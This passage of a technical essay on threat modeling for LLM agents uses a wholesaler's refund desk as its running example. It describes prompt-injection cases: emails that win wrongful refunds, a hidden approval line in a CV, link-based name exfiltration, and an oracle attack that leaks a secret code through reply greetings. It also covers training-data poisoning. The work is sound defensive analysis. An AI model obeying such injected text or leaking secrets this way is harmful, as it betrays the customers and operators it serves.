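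The table contains two problems that the order desk's STRIDE analysis missed. The first is a desk that answers customers but never pays them, which STRIDE's denial of service category doesn't cover because the desk isn't down. The second is the weekend gap, a mistake in a safeguard that the wholesaler had added against fraud. STPA can also treat the agent's advice as a command to the customer, so "the agent says a cracked teapot is safe for boiling water" gets a row in the table, although the analysis doesn't supply a constraint that reliably prevents it.

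The four tools give only 16 combinations to check, but each combination can produce several entries, and *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that STPA is widely considered difficult to carry out. STPA also gives little help with inventing attacks. Ayush Paul got a user's name out of Claude by having it follow links that spelled the name, and every page visit was a permitted command. Asking whether a visit came too early or lasted too long would probably not have led an analyst to think of this attack.

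## Residual risk: what remains and who accepts it

Even with every constraint in place, the order desk will still pay some refunds that it doesn't owe. A clerk checking the held payments will sometimes overlook a miscounted claim, and someone will occasionally persuade the agent by email to pay a refund just under the cap. Microsoft tells teams to expect such risk from AI systems and contrasts this with traditional threat modeling, which it says "assumes that risks can be 100% mitigated".

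### Inherent, residual and acceptable risk

Inherent risk is the risk before anyone adds safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. For the order desk, the inherent risk is that of the agent with its four unrestricted tools. The glossary entry *residual risk*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives three definitions from different government documents. Two are almost identical and define it as the "portion of risk remaining" once an organization has applied its security measures. The third defines it as the risk that remains after "risk responses have been documented and performed".

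The wording of the definition matters when a company transfers a risk. The wholesaler's contract with its payment provider moves part of the cost of fraud to the provider, but it doesn't make fraud less common, and somebody still loses the money. A contract is a risk response but hardly a security measure, so it lowers the wholesaler's residual risk only under the third definition.

Tolerable or acceptable risk is the level of risk that the people in charge are prepared to live with. *Appendix C Glossary of Terms*, a security glossary that borrows from NIST, describes it as a "reasonable level of potential loss/disruption for a specific IT system". A team estimates residual risk but has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the estimate is above that level, the team can add safeguards, make the system do less, or abandon the system.

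### Whether the older practice assumed full mitigation

These terms are useful because the field does not expect to remove every risk. Shared Assessments (2019) quotes an older NIST guide as stating, "There is a residual risk associated with each threat." NIST's definition of adequate security, which the US health preparedness agency ASPR reproduces in its glossary, requires only security "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of harm".

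Accepting a risk has also been an option in threat modeling since Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 paper, and in the parser version of the order desk, the delay after a flood of mail was accepted. Teams also rank threats, which they wouldn't need to do if they expected to eliminate them all. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of ranking in an industrial case study. Participants who assessed risk early found twice as many high-priority threats as those who assessed it last. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner.

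A team could still believe that it had dealt with everything on its list, but the list is usually incomplete. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, measured how incomplete such lists were. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science applied STRIDE to a newspaper's digital publishing system in teams of about four. In the first two years, two experts decided which threats in a published catalog applied to the system. They then checked each team's report for threats it had found, missed or wrongly included.

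The ten teams in those two years found an average of 21.1 valid threats and missed 38.7. The average team found 36% of the threats that applied to its system, and 81% of the threats it reported were correct. In the third year, four teams analyzed a larger version of the system that already had some security controls, and these figures fell to 31% and 76%. Teams that spent more hours didn't reliably do better. Most students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to the remaining risk.

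The teams' results varied widely. One found 53 threats and missed two, but it also reported 15 incorrect ones, the most of any team. Another found eight and missed 52. Experienced analysts might do better than students, but these students had several lectures and a supervised lab session, whereas Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training. The measure was also lenient in one respect, because the experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalog.

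Larger systems make the task harder. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that uses LLMs to process customers' emails and write market reports. Its diagram has 46 elements, about as many as the diagrams from the third year of the student study. Applying the rules of Hernan and colleagues to this diagram would produce 166 questions.

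So traditional threat modeling left two kinds of residual risk, the risk that a team knew about and accepted, and the risk from threats that the team had missed, which nobody had accepted. Microsoft's claim is wrong as a description of the practice, though it may describe how some teams thought about the threats listed in their tables. If every row is marked "mitigated", a reader can easily forget about threats that the table omits.

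### Known weaknesses that stay open

A narrower version of Microsoft's claim is true. Suppose a tester finds an SQL injection flaw in the wholesaler's search page. A programmer replaces the pasted-together command with a parameterized query, the tester checks the new code, and the wholesaler closes the finding. That page is no longer vulnerable to SQL injection, whatever customers type. The remaining risk comes from pages that nobody has checked.

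Suppose the tester finds an email that gets an undeserved refund from the agent. The wholesaler can block that wording, switch to a more robust model, or lower the refund cap, but none of these closes the finding, because different wording may still work. David C of the NCSC warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. He is also wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and he wants risk owners to know that no product or appliance will remove the risk.

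Older systems also had known weaknesses that nobody could remove. Employees fall for fraudulent emails, customers reuse passwords that have been stolen, and a large enough flood of traffic will overwhelm almost any server. A company can only make these events rarer or less harmful. But when a flaw was in the company's own program, the programmers could usually fix it once they knew about it. With an LLM, the company's own program can also have a known weakness that nobody can remove.

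The wholesaler can still prevent particular consequences, as the scoped credential does by keeping other customers' records from reaching the sender. The threat table should therefore have two entries. "An email makes the agent ask for another customer's record" stays open, with an estimate of how often it happens. "Another customer's record reaches the sender" is closed, with a citation to the code.

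### One in a million, three billion times a day

The open entries need a priority order. Microsoft argues that the traditional method of multiplying impact by likelihood fails for systems at massive scale because it makes severe but unlikely risks look small.

An analyst can sensibly measure a risk by multiplying the impact of a failure by the number of failures expected in a period, such as a day or a year. Suppose a service has 3 billion interactions a day, and one in a million causes a failure that costs 50 euros. The service will have 3,000 such failures a day, which cost 150,000 euros. An analyst who calculates only the expected loss from a single interaction gets 0.00005 euros and may dismiss the risk.

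Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the same problem of scale. Before release, developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a deployed model may process billions a day. For some failures, a single case is already too many, so the number that matters is the chance of at least one. If query i has a probability pᵢ of producing the bad output, and each of n queries runs once, that chance is

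1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, except that each query can have its own probability. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test is unlikely to include. Jones and colleagues therefore try to estimate those probabilities from a small test. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad output, even if it never did so in the test, and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

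The researchers found that the risk from the rarest, most dangerous queries follows a regular pattern. Each query has some probability of producing the bad output. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Among the riskiest queries, −log Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose a test shows that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output, and that one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, a drop of one third. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably miss that one-in-100,000 query, which would produce the bad output about once in 60 tries.

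Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but a factor of ten in either direction is a wide range for a budget. The forecasts also assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt, though the order desk's attackers may well do so.

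### Why severe outcomes should still come first

Microsoft's conclusion that impact should set priorities has better support than its argument about scale, partly because likelihood is often much harder to estimate than impact. The wholesaler knows it has 40,000 customer records, but its guess about how often someone will find a way around the credential could be wrong by a factor of 100. If it ranks risks by impact times likelihood, the order will mostly reflect that guess. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives "Estimate the likelihood that an attacker will..." as an example of a task that readers of AI guidance can't complete, since they may know no more than whoever wrote it.

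Another reason is that averages hide losses a company can't recover from. Losing 1,000 euros every year and losing one million euros once in 1,000 years have the same yearly average. The wholesaler can pay for the first out of its ordinary income, but the second might bankrupt it. Customers whose addresses leak can't get their privacy back either, however rare leaks are.

Attackers also raise the likelihood, because an attacker who finds a rare dangerous email will keep sending it. The impact changes less because it depends on what the tools allow.

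If the team ranks by impact alone, an imaginative analyst can attach a disaster to almost any row, leaving twenty top priorities and no way to choose between them. The team also needs likelihood to decide how much a safeguard is worth, because spending 10,000 euros a year to prevent an expected loss of 365 makes no sense. A reasonable compromise is to start with the worst outcomes and ask whether ordinary code can rule them out cheaply, as the scoped credential does. The wholesaler can then estimate how often the remaining outcomes will happen and what they will cost.

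### Seven incidents a year

Suppose the order desk gets ten hostile emails a day and each has a 0.2% chance of obtaining a wrongful refund, which is the success rate for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. That gives 10 × 365 × 0.002 = 7.3 incidents a year. With refunds capped at 50 euros each, the expected loss is about 365 euros a year.

If the attempts are independent, the number will vary by chance, with between 3 and 13 incidents in about 96% of years. But the estimate depends much more on its assumptions than on chance:

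| Change to the assumptions | Incidents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 a year | 365 euros a year |
| 100 hostile emails a day instead of ten | 73 a year | 3,650 euros a year |
| A success rate of 3.70%, as in the browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards | 135 a year | About 6,750 euros a year |
| A working email spreads among customers, who use all 20 daily refunds until someone notices after 30 days | 600 in a month | 30,000 euros in a month |

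The number of hostile emails is a guess, and the wholesaler will have a better figure only after running the desk for a while. The success rate comes from a benchmark that used different tools and instructions. The last row drops the assumption that attempts succeed at a constant rate and nobody learns from a success. That scenario would take 600 separate orders, because the payment provider rejects a second refund on the same order, but a wording that any customer can copy could spread to that many.

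The calculation also leaves out customers who lie about broken cups, mistakes the agent makes without an attacker, larger refunds that a clerk wrongly approves, and harmful text in replies. Each of these needs its own estimate.

Still, it shows how much the residual risk depends on the limits in the tool code. With the original read-record and send-mail tools, the same model and the same attack success rate could have led to seven leaks a year, each of up to 40,000 records.

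### Expected and acceptable

The wholesaler could predict seven small wrongful refunds a year or seven large leaks a year. Most wholesalers would accept the refunds, but no responsible one would accept the leaks. In Microsoft's phrase "an expected property of non-determinism", "expected" means predictable, and being able to predict a failure is not a reason to accept it.

This distinction applies to the design through the NCSC's rule that an LLM may be the wrong choice if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. A team can apply the rule to one function at a time. The refund function passes, because the wholesaler can afford the likely loss and code limits the worst possible loss. Advice about cracked glass probably fails, because no code limits the harm a wrong answer can do.

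The "never do" boundaries that Microsoft wants teams to set are only as strong as whatever enforces them. A team can guarantee "Never send one customer's record to another" because the credential and the address check enforce it. If "Never tell a customer that damaged glass is safe" appears only in the prompt, the agent would break it about seven times a year, assuming a failure rate of 0.2% and ten relevant questions a day. The NCSC's rule applies to any function with a boundary that depends on the model alone.

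The wholesaler can reasonably accept the 365 euros because it pays them itself. It has much less standing to accept a burn or a leaked address on its customers' behalf. The glossary defines acceptable risk as a "reasonable level" of loss for an IT system, but it doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable or whose loss counts.

### Residual risk in the EU AI Act

European law partly answers these questions for AI systems it classes as high-risk. David C describes one that would qualify. A recruiter asks an LLM to score a CV against the job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.

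European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text of the AI Act's rules on risk management for such systems. The residual risk from each relevant hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". The article therefore assumes that some risk will remain. It also sets out how the provider, the company responsible for the system, should get there:

1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
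2. Where appropriate, add controls for the risks that it can't eliminate.
3. Give the organizations that use the system the required information and, where appropriate, training.

For the CV screener, the provider could extract only the text a human reader would see, which removes the hidden line. A candidate could still put instructions in visible text, so the provider might also limit the score's effect. For example, it could require a recruiter to read the CV before rejecting a low-scoring candidate, and let a high score lead to an interview but not an offer. A warning that "the score may be wrong" would satisfy only the third item.

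Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defines in advance. For the screener, a threshold might cap the share of planted instructions that change a score. Setting the cap before seeing the results makes it harder for the provider to declare whatever rate the model achieves acceptable. Testing with a fixed set of planted instructions would still make the screener look safer than it is if real candidates adapt.

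The rules cover only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Prompt injection should qualify, since a provider can reduce it even if nobody can eliminate it. The article does not specify who judges whether a residual risk is acceptable, and in practice the provider will usually be the first to do so. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable and argued for weighing costs against benefits, for guidance from regulators, and for involving more of the people affected. The proposal required "any" residual risk to be acceptable, whereas the final text refers to the "relevant" residual risk.

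The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the CV screener, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of other products. The European Union set these dates in an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in its official journal on 24 July 2026. The order desk would probably not count as high-risk, so the wholesaler has to decide for itself how much residual risk is acceptable.

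### "It worked last time"

The security researcher Johann Rehberger raises an objection that applies to any practice that assumes failures will happen. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, he borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", the process by which an organization gets used to breaking its own safety standards because nothing bad has happened yet. Before the Challenger shuttle disaster, engineers had data showing erosion in colder temperatures, but managers repeatedly explained it away because earlier flights had succeeded.

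Rehberger sees the same pattern in AI agents. Vendors let a model's output trigger serious actions, this usually goes well, and people drop the human checks because "it worked last time." Temporary shortcuts become normal, especially under competitive pressure. Vendors warn users that an agent might compromise their computers, yet they keep promoting it and sometimes set insecure defaults. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post about Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

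A month without incidents is weak evidence that the order desk's risk has fallen. With ten hostile emails a day and a success rate of 0.2%, the chance of such a month is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%, even though the risk hasn't changed. If a manager removed the refund cap after a quiet month because it annoyed customers, the next incident could cost the wholesaler far more than 50 euros.

Rehberger's objection doesn't refute the advice to plan for failure. He also calls LLMs unreliable actors and wants security controls to operate on their output, which is close to what Microsoft recommends. The danger is in the phrase "not a failure of engineering". It fits the seven small refunds, which remain after the wholesaler has done what it reasonably can. But the wholesaler could also have used it after leaving all four tools unrestricted and losing 40,000 records, because residual risk is whatever remains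 after the chosen safeguards, even if there are none.

A better test is whether a known safeguard could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. At PocketOS, people could expect the coding agent to make a mistake eventually, but the overly broad token and the lack of an undo were engineering failures, whether or not anyone could have controlled the model.

The same test helps with harm that a company shifts to its users. A line such as "AI can make mistakes, please check" under every reply would let the wholesaler record the risk as transferred to its customers, but they haven't agreed to take it on, as an insurer or payment provider does for a price. A customer asks about a cracked teapot because they can't find the answer themselves, so they can't check the reply either.

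### Logs and prepared responses

After accepting a risk, the wholesaler still needs to detect any incident that results. The most expensive incident in the table of assumptions is expensive mainly because nobody notices it for 30 days.

Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context, attributing each action to the inputs, agents, tools or data sources behind it, and flagging cases where untrusted data influenced the output. The flag is less useful at the order desk than in an office assistant, because a stranger's email influences every refund. A log of full prompts contains customers' emails and records, so the wholesaler has to restrict who can read it and delete old entries.

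David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker needs 500 attempts on average. However, most failed attempts produce no failed tool call, because the model ignores the instruction and answers normally. A call that the model makes and the tool code blocks is the more valuable signal. An agent that requests another customer's record, for example, has already been deceived or made a serious mistake, even though no data has leaked.

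Microsoft wants teams to design their responses in advance instead of improvising them under pressure. Some can be automatic, such as limiting the rate of requests, revoking access or turning off a feature. Others need a person's judgment, especially when someone may get hurt. For the order desk, the plan might look like this:

| Signal | Automatic response | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for another customer's record | The tool code refuses and ends the run | Reads the email and searches the log for similar ones |
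| The 20 daily refunds run out before noon | Later refunds go to a clerk | Checks the held payments and cancels false ones |
| A reply contains a link to an outside site | Code removes the link | Finds out where the address came from |
| A customer reports an injury after following the agent's advice | None | Calls the customer and turns off answers about product safety |

The last response only works if the wholesaler has built a way to turn off those answers without shutting down the whole desk. The wholesaler should also test this control before needing it.

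### Who will read the outputs

Shostack doubts that companies will keep up this kind of attention. In his strategy post, he lists "Regularly monitor and review the LLM outputs" among the unrealistic tasks in AI guidance, because experience shows that businesses won't fund it. At the order desk, for example, reading 1,000 exchanges a day at one minute each would take almost 17 hours, or the full working day of two clerks, and the wholesaler bought the agent so that clerks wouldn't have to read every message.

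A clerk at the wholesaler could read a random sample of 20 exchanges a day in 20 minutes. If the agent makes a given mistake in 1% of its replies, the clerk has an 87% chance of seeing at least one example within ten working days. But each of the seven successful injections a year has only a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the clerk would most likely miss all of them. Sampling is good at finding frequent faults, such as regularly refunding too few cups. To detect rare attacks, the wholesaler has to rely on the signals in the table, which take little time to watch because they seldom occur.

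Shostack's objection is therefore a strong argument against constantly reviewing everything, but a weaker one against reviews triggered by a specific event. Companies with high-risk systems in the EU won't be entirely free to choose, because Article 9 requires regular review throughout a system's life and evaluation of the risks found through monitoring after release.

The most important trigger is a change of model. When the provider releases a new one, the entries in the threat table that cite code, such as the limit on records, remain valid, but those that cite tests do not, because a newer model can get worse in some respects, as Opus 5.5 did. If the wholesaler marks each entry as "code" or "test", it knows which ones to recheck. It should also review the table after adding a tool, editing a prompt or adding a source of text. A new tool may change the code entries too.

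An acceptance of risk should expire in the same way. The wholesaler's record might read: "The head of sales accepts up to 1,000 euros a year in wrongful refunds through email. This assumes the current model, the 50-euro cap and about ten hostile emails a day. The acceptance is valid for twelve months or until any of these conditions changes." If the provider replaces the model, the acceptance doesn't cover the new one until someone reruns the tests.

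## Methods for AI systems and whether they form a separate discipline

The wholesaler's threat table now has rows from STRIDE, Microsoft's advice and STPA, and filling them in took some knowledge of language models. Several published methods are meant to lead a team through such an analysis in one procedure. Most still use some kind of system diagram but change what the analyst looks for in it.

### New meanings for STRIDE's letters

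The smallest change is to keep the six types of threat and reinterpret them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, propose these meanings:

| STRIDE | STRIDE-AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A website offers free access to a well-known model and records users' prompts. |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants examples in the training data. |
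| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Nobody can trace a harmful output because the logs are off. |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated questions recover patients' data from a medical model. |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | An attacker sends inputs that take as much computing as possible. |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets the model to ignore its safety training. |

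These are useful additions but poor replacements. At the order desk, the worst information disclosure is an email that makes the agent send out other customers' records. Those records come from a database, not the model's training data, so a team that asked only about model inversion would miss the threat. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) also reinterprets the letters for LLMs and names the matching category, if any, in OWASP's list of LLM risks.

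*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a seventh letter to STRIDE, an A for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, false information planted in an agent's memory, and unsafe tool calls. The original six types of threat keep their meaning, but the new one is less helpful to an analyst who doesn't already know the attacks. With tampering, an analyst can look at any arrow in the diagram and ask whether someone could change the data on the way, but the new category offers no such general question. Bandara and colleagues try to solve this by training several models to read diagrams and list threats, and using another model to merge the lists.

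### Assets and layers

Other methods start from the assets that need protection. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel list eight types of AI asset in *Threat Modeling for AI*: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings such as the model's size and learning rate), the criteria for developers' tests, and the results of those tests. For each asset, they ask which of nine capabilities an attacker might gain. Four are degrees of reading the asset, four are degrees of changing it, and the ninth is making it unavailable.

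At the order desk, a customer fully controls one part of the prompt, the email. The email also gives them weaker control over the whole prompt, which they can add to but not rewrite, and some influence over the output. The analyst records these capabilities once. When a researcher publishes a new attack, the analyst compares the capabilities it requires with the record. An attack that requires the model's confidence scores would fail at the order desk, because the desk never sends them to anyone.

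Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast their approach with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog that arranges attackers' techniques by stage, from reconnaissance to data theft. An analyst using such a catalog has to go through the product again for every new attack. They consider the two approaches complementary and support their own with worked examples instead of measurements.

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built a tool, ThreatFinderAI, on a similar idea. The user draws the system with 72 ready-made symbols for AI assets. The tool then looks up known threats and safeguards for each symbol in sources that include ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange.

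In MAESTRO, the analyst looks for threats in each of seven layers of an agent system: the underlying models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of people and other agents. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to an agent that monitors network traffic, and they call STRIDE inadequate for such agents. But STRIDE has categories for both attacks they tried on their prototype: a denial of service with replayed traffic, and tampering with a log file that the agent used as memory. MAESTRO's layers may still remind a team to examine the agent's memory, which it might otherwise overlook.

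Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) use MAESTRO more convincingly in *Beyond the Mandate*, which analyzes Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The protocol lets AI shopping agents pay on behalf of their users and relies on signed mandates, which record what the user authorized. A signature protects the purchase data from later changes, but it doesn't stop a product description from misleading the agent before anyone signs. The researchers listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one kind of deployment, and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. The wholesaler would have the same problem if it signed its refund instructions, because a refund caused by a false email would still carry a valid signature.

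### The model as a suspect

NCC Group's method changes how analysts treat the model, which nccdavid says can be an asset that attackers want to copy, a control that other parts of the system rely on, and a potential attacker. At the order desk, the model becomes a control if the wholesaler asks it to judge whether people who write in are who they claim to be. An analyst who sees the model only as an asset would not consider what happens when that judgment is wrong.

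The attacks nccdavid lists include the oracle attack, which extracts a secret through harmless-looking answers. Suppose the agent's instructions contain a secret discount code, and a filter deletes any reply that includes it. An attacker can ask the agent to begin its reply with "Hello" if the first digit of the code is below 5, and with "Dear" otherwise. Each reply roughly halves the possibilities, so four emails are enough for one digit. The model may answer inconsistently, but the attacker can repeat the question. The address check doesn't help, because each reply correctly goes to the sender. The only reliable safeguard is to keep the code out of the prompt.

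Teams can use catalogs such as ATLAS and OWASP's list of ten LLM risks to learn about attacks like this one, which few people would think of on their own, but the catalogs take time to work through. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy reports from Shostack's consultancy that clients' engineers who spend an afternoon on a catalog keep finding threats they had already found with STRIDE.

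### PHANTOM-B at the order desk

Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, responds to this complaint with a list of eight items that fits on a wallet card. He wrote it for companies that run an LLM on their own servers or use one through a provider, and he leaves out threats to companies that train one. A team using the list draws one ordinary data flow diagram, then applies STRIDE to the whole diagram and PHANTOM-B to the parts that contain the LLM.

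| Item | At the order desk | In the STRIDE table? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An email persuades the agent that damaged goods now earn a triple refund. | Yes, under elevation of privilege, if the analyst has heard of it |
| Hallucination | The agent promises a discount that doesn't exist. | No |
| Anthropomorphization | The wholesaler writes "never reveal other customers' data" in the prompt and expects the agent to feel bound by it. | No |
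| Non-explainability | A customer asks why the agent refused a refund, and nobody can say. | Partly, under repudiation |
| Training issues | The provider's training data contains text that makes the model misbehave when it reads a certain phrase. | Only if the diagram includes the provider's training |
| Over-reliance | A clerk approves large refunds after reading only the agent's summary. | No |
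| Missing security engineering | The read-record tool accepts any customer number. | Yes, under information disclosure |
| Biases | The agent refunds fluent writers more readily. | No |

Two of these entries are new for the wholesaler. The earlier analysis covered a customer who denies having asked for a refund, but not one who wants to know why a refund was refused. Shostack gives the example of a company that screens job applications with an LLM and has to explain why it chose one applicant over another. The company needs its own explanation, because the model would only make up a plausible one.

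The other new entry is poisoned training data. Shostack cites research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. A wholesaler that rents a model can't inspect or change its training data, but it can consider the risk when choosing one.

Shostack's advice on anthropomorphization is less certain. He suspects that an instruction like "do not do X" may make X more likely, and the recap on the Shostack + Friends Blog states more firmly that such instructions tend to backfire. Neither source includes measurements. In Reflection AI's test of Beam, such an instruction did help against a fixed attack template. The wholesaler can keep these instructions as long as it doesn't depend on them.

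The list mixes different kinds of items. Prompt injection is an attack, hallucination is a failure of the model, and anthropomorphization is a mistake people make about the model. For "missing security engineering", the team mostly has to go back to STRIDE. Shostack partly addresses this problem by presenting the items as prompts for discussion, not as categories, so a team that has found a threat doesn't need to decide whether it counts as hallucination or over-reliance.

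His paper also compares PHANTOM-B with other tools, rating it as easy to learn and use, and as giving little detail but covering many threats that other methods don't. These are the inventor's own ratings, and the paper doesn't test them. The blog reports that the company developed the list on its own projects and then with clients that included global banks, but gives no results from that work.

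### Three methods on one company's mail system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did try several methods on the same system. In June 2025 they searched the research literature for ways to analyze software with generative AI. Out of 337 results, eight papers met their criteria, and they chose three methods published in 2024:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE-based threats and safeguards for data, models, environments and processes.
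- ADMIn lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is the tool with its own symbols.

The researchers count three of the mail system's ten processes as LLM-assisted, but they analyzed four: reading PDF files, processing emails, preparing customer records, and writing reports. They examined these four and the data flows in and out of them, then recorded which of OWASP's ten risks they found with each method, and where.

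| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Supply chain (for example, a compromised model or library) | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling (using output without checking it) | None | None | None |
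| Excessive agency (more tools or rights than the task needs) | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in some search databases) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption (running up computing costs) | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

Of the nine risks that applied to the system, the AI-as-a-Service framework identified three, the other two methods identified four each, and all three methods missed five. Excessive agency is the most worrying omission, because the most expensive failures at the order desk and at PocketOS depended on tools or tokens that could do too much. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say the methods missed supply-chain threats because none of them has symbols or threat lists for things like third-party libraries.

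The researchers didn't apply plain STRIDE to the system, so the study can't show that the adapted methods find more. There is reason to doubt that they would have found much more. For example, the AI-as-a-Service framework has no entry for data poisoning, but the researchers credited it with that risk because STRIDE's tampering category can cover it. By the same standard, plain STRIDE could have earned credit for poisoning through tampering, for leaks of sensitive information through information disclosure, and for unbounded consumption through denial of service, which would have equaled the framework's score. Asking about elevation of privilege might also have led an analyst to excessive agency. Prompt injection would have been harder to find for anyone who hadn't heard of it.

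OWASP's list is also a rough measure. A method gets credit for naming a listed risk whether the threat is serious or trivial in the system being modeled, and it gets no credit for finding a real threat that isn't on the list.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven dimensions, including the effort needed for regular use. But the developers had only read a report about the methods, not used them, so their scores for effort are guesses. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving human behavior, which fits the table. The developers wanted templates, a short training session and integration with their existing task-tracking software.

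### A fall from 80% to 15%

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report a more impressive result for STRIDE-AI. They tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model by current standards. They wrote 50 hostile prompts of five kinds and ran each one three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first and 15% of the time after the researchers added two safeguards.

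The safeguards removed markup from retrieved documents and put tags around the text of each email. The drop from 80% to 15% measures how those two changes performed against those 50 prompts. Nobody analyzed the same chatbot with another method, so the result doesn't show whether STRIDE-AI led to different safeguards than another method would have. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list, and marking outside text is a standard response to it, so a team that had read only that list might well have made the same changes.

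The result is limited even as a test of the safeguards, because the prompts stayed the same after the change. Spotlighting also did well against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones. The figures seem to be rounded, since each kind of attack had 30 runs and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives the 85% that the researchers report for role-play attacks. They acknowledge that using only one test system is the main weakness of their validation.

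### The missing comparison

Tests of the other methods have similar gaps. Bandara and colleagues show that their models fitted the training examples better over time and that, after training, one model found three threats in a diagram instead of one. They also report signs of overfitting, so the models may have learned the examples too closely to do as well on new diagrams. They don't compare ASTRIDE with plain STRIDE. For *FRAME* (2025), a method for ranking attacks on machine-learning systems, three experts jointly rated its output for six real systems. Reviewers who start from a finished list can easily miss threats that the method missed.

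Von der Assen and colleagues came closer to an experiment. Four experts drew up a threat model with 44 threats for a healthcare platform. Seven people without security knowledge then analyzed the same platform with ThreatFinderAI. Four of the seven found all the relevant threats, including a pharmacist with little understanding of AI. This is encouraging, but participants chose from the tool's database of 96 threats, which included all 44 on the experts' list. Accepting every suggestion would therefore also have found all 44, along with 52 others. The study had no comparison group doing the same task with another method.

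The study by Aviv and colleagues comes closest to providing a baseline. They ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which an LLM carries out the STRIDE analysis, and it at least partly identified 32 of their 48 threats (67%). They found no public materials that would let them reproduce STRIDE-AI or ASTRIDE.

The 16 threats STRIDE-GPT missed are some evidence that STRIDE leaves gaps in agent systems, but the comparison is hard to interpret. The 48 threats came from the researchers' own MAESTRO analysis, so STRIDE-GPT could at best match that list. An LLM decided which threats matched, and an LLM rather than a human team applied STRIDE. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well language models sort threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better but were still not reliable.

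A proper experiment would randomly assign many teams to each method. Results varied widely even among the student teams that all applied STRIDE to the same newspaper system, so with only one team per method, a large difference could come entirely from differences between the teams. The experts' answer list should draw on several methods, so that no method is judged against its own results, and the researchers should count false threats and working hours as well as missed threats.

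The experiment would also need three groups: one using plain STRIDE, one using STRIDE with a two-page handout about prompt injection and similar attacks, and one using a method made for AI. If the handout group did as well as the AI-method group, the benefit would come from knowing about the attacks and not from the method. None of the studies described here separates the effect of the method from the effect of that knowledge.

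### What Microsoft and Shostack disagree about

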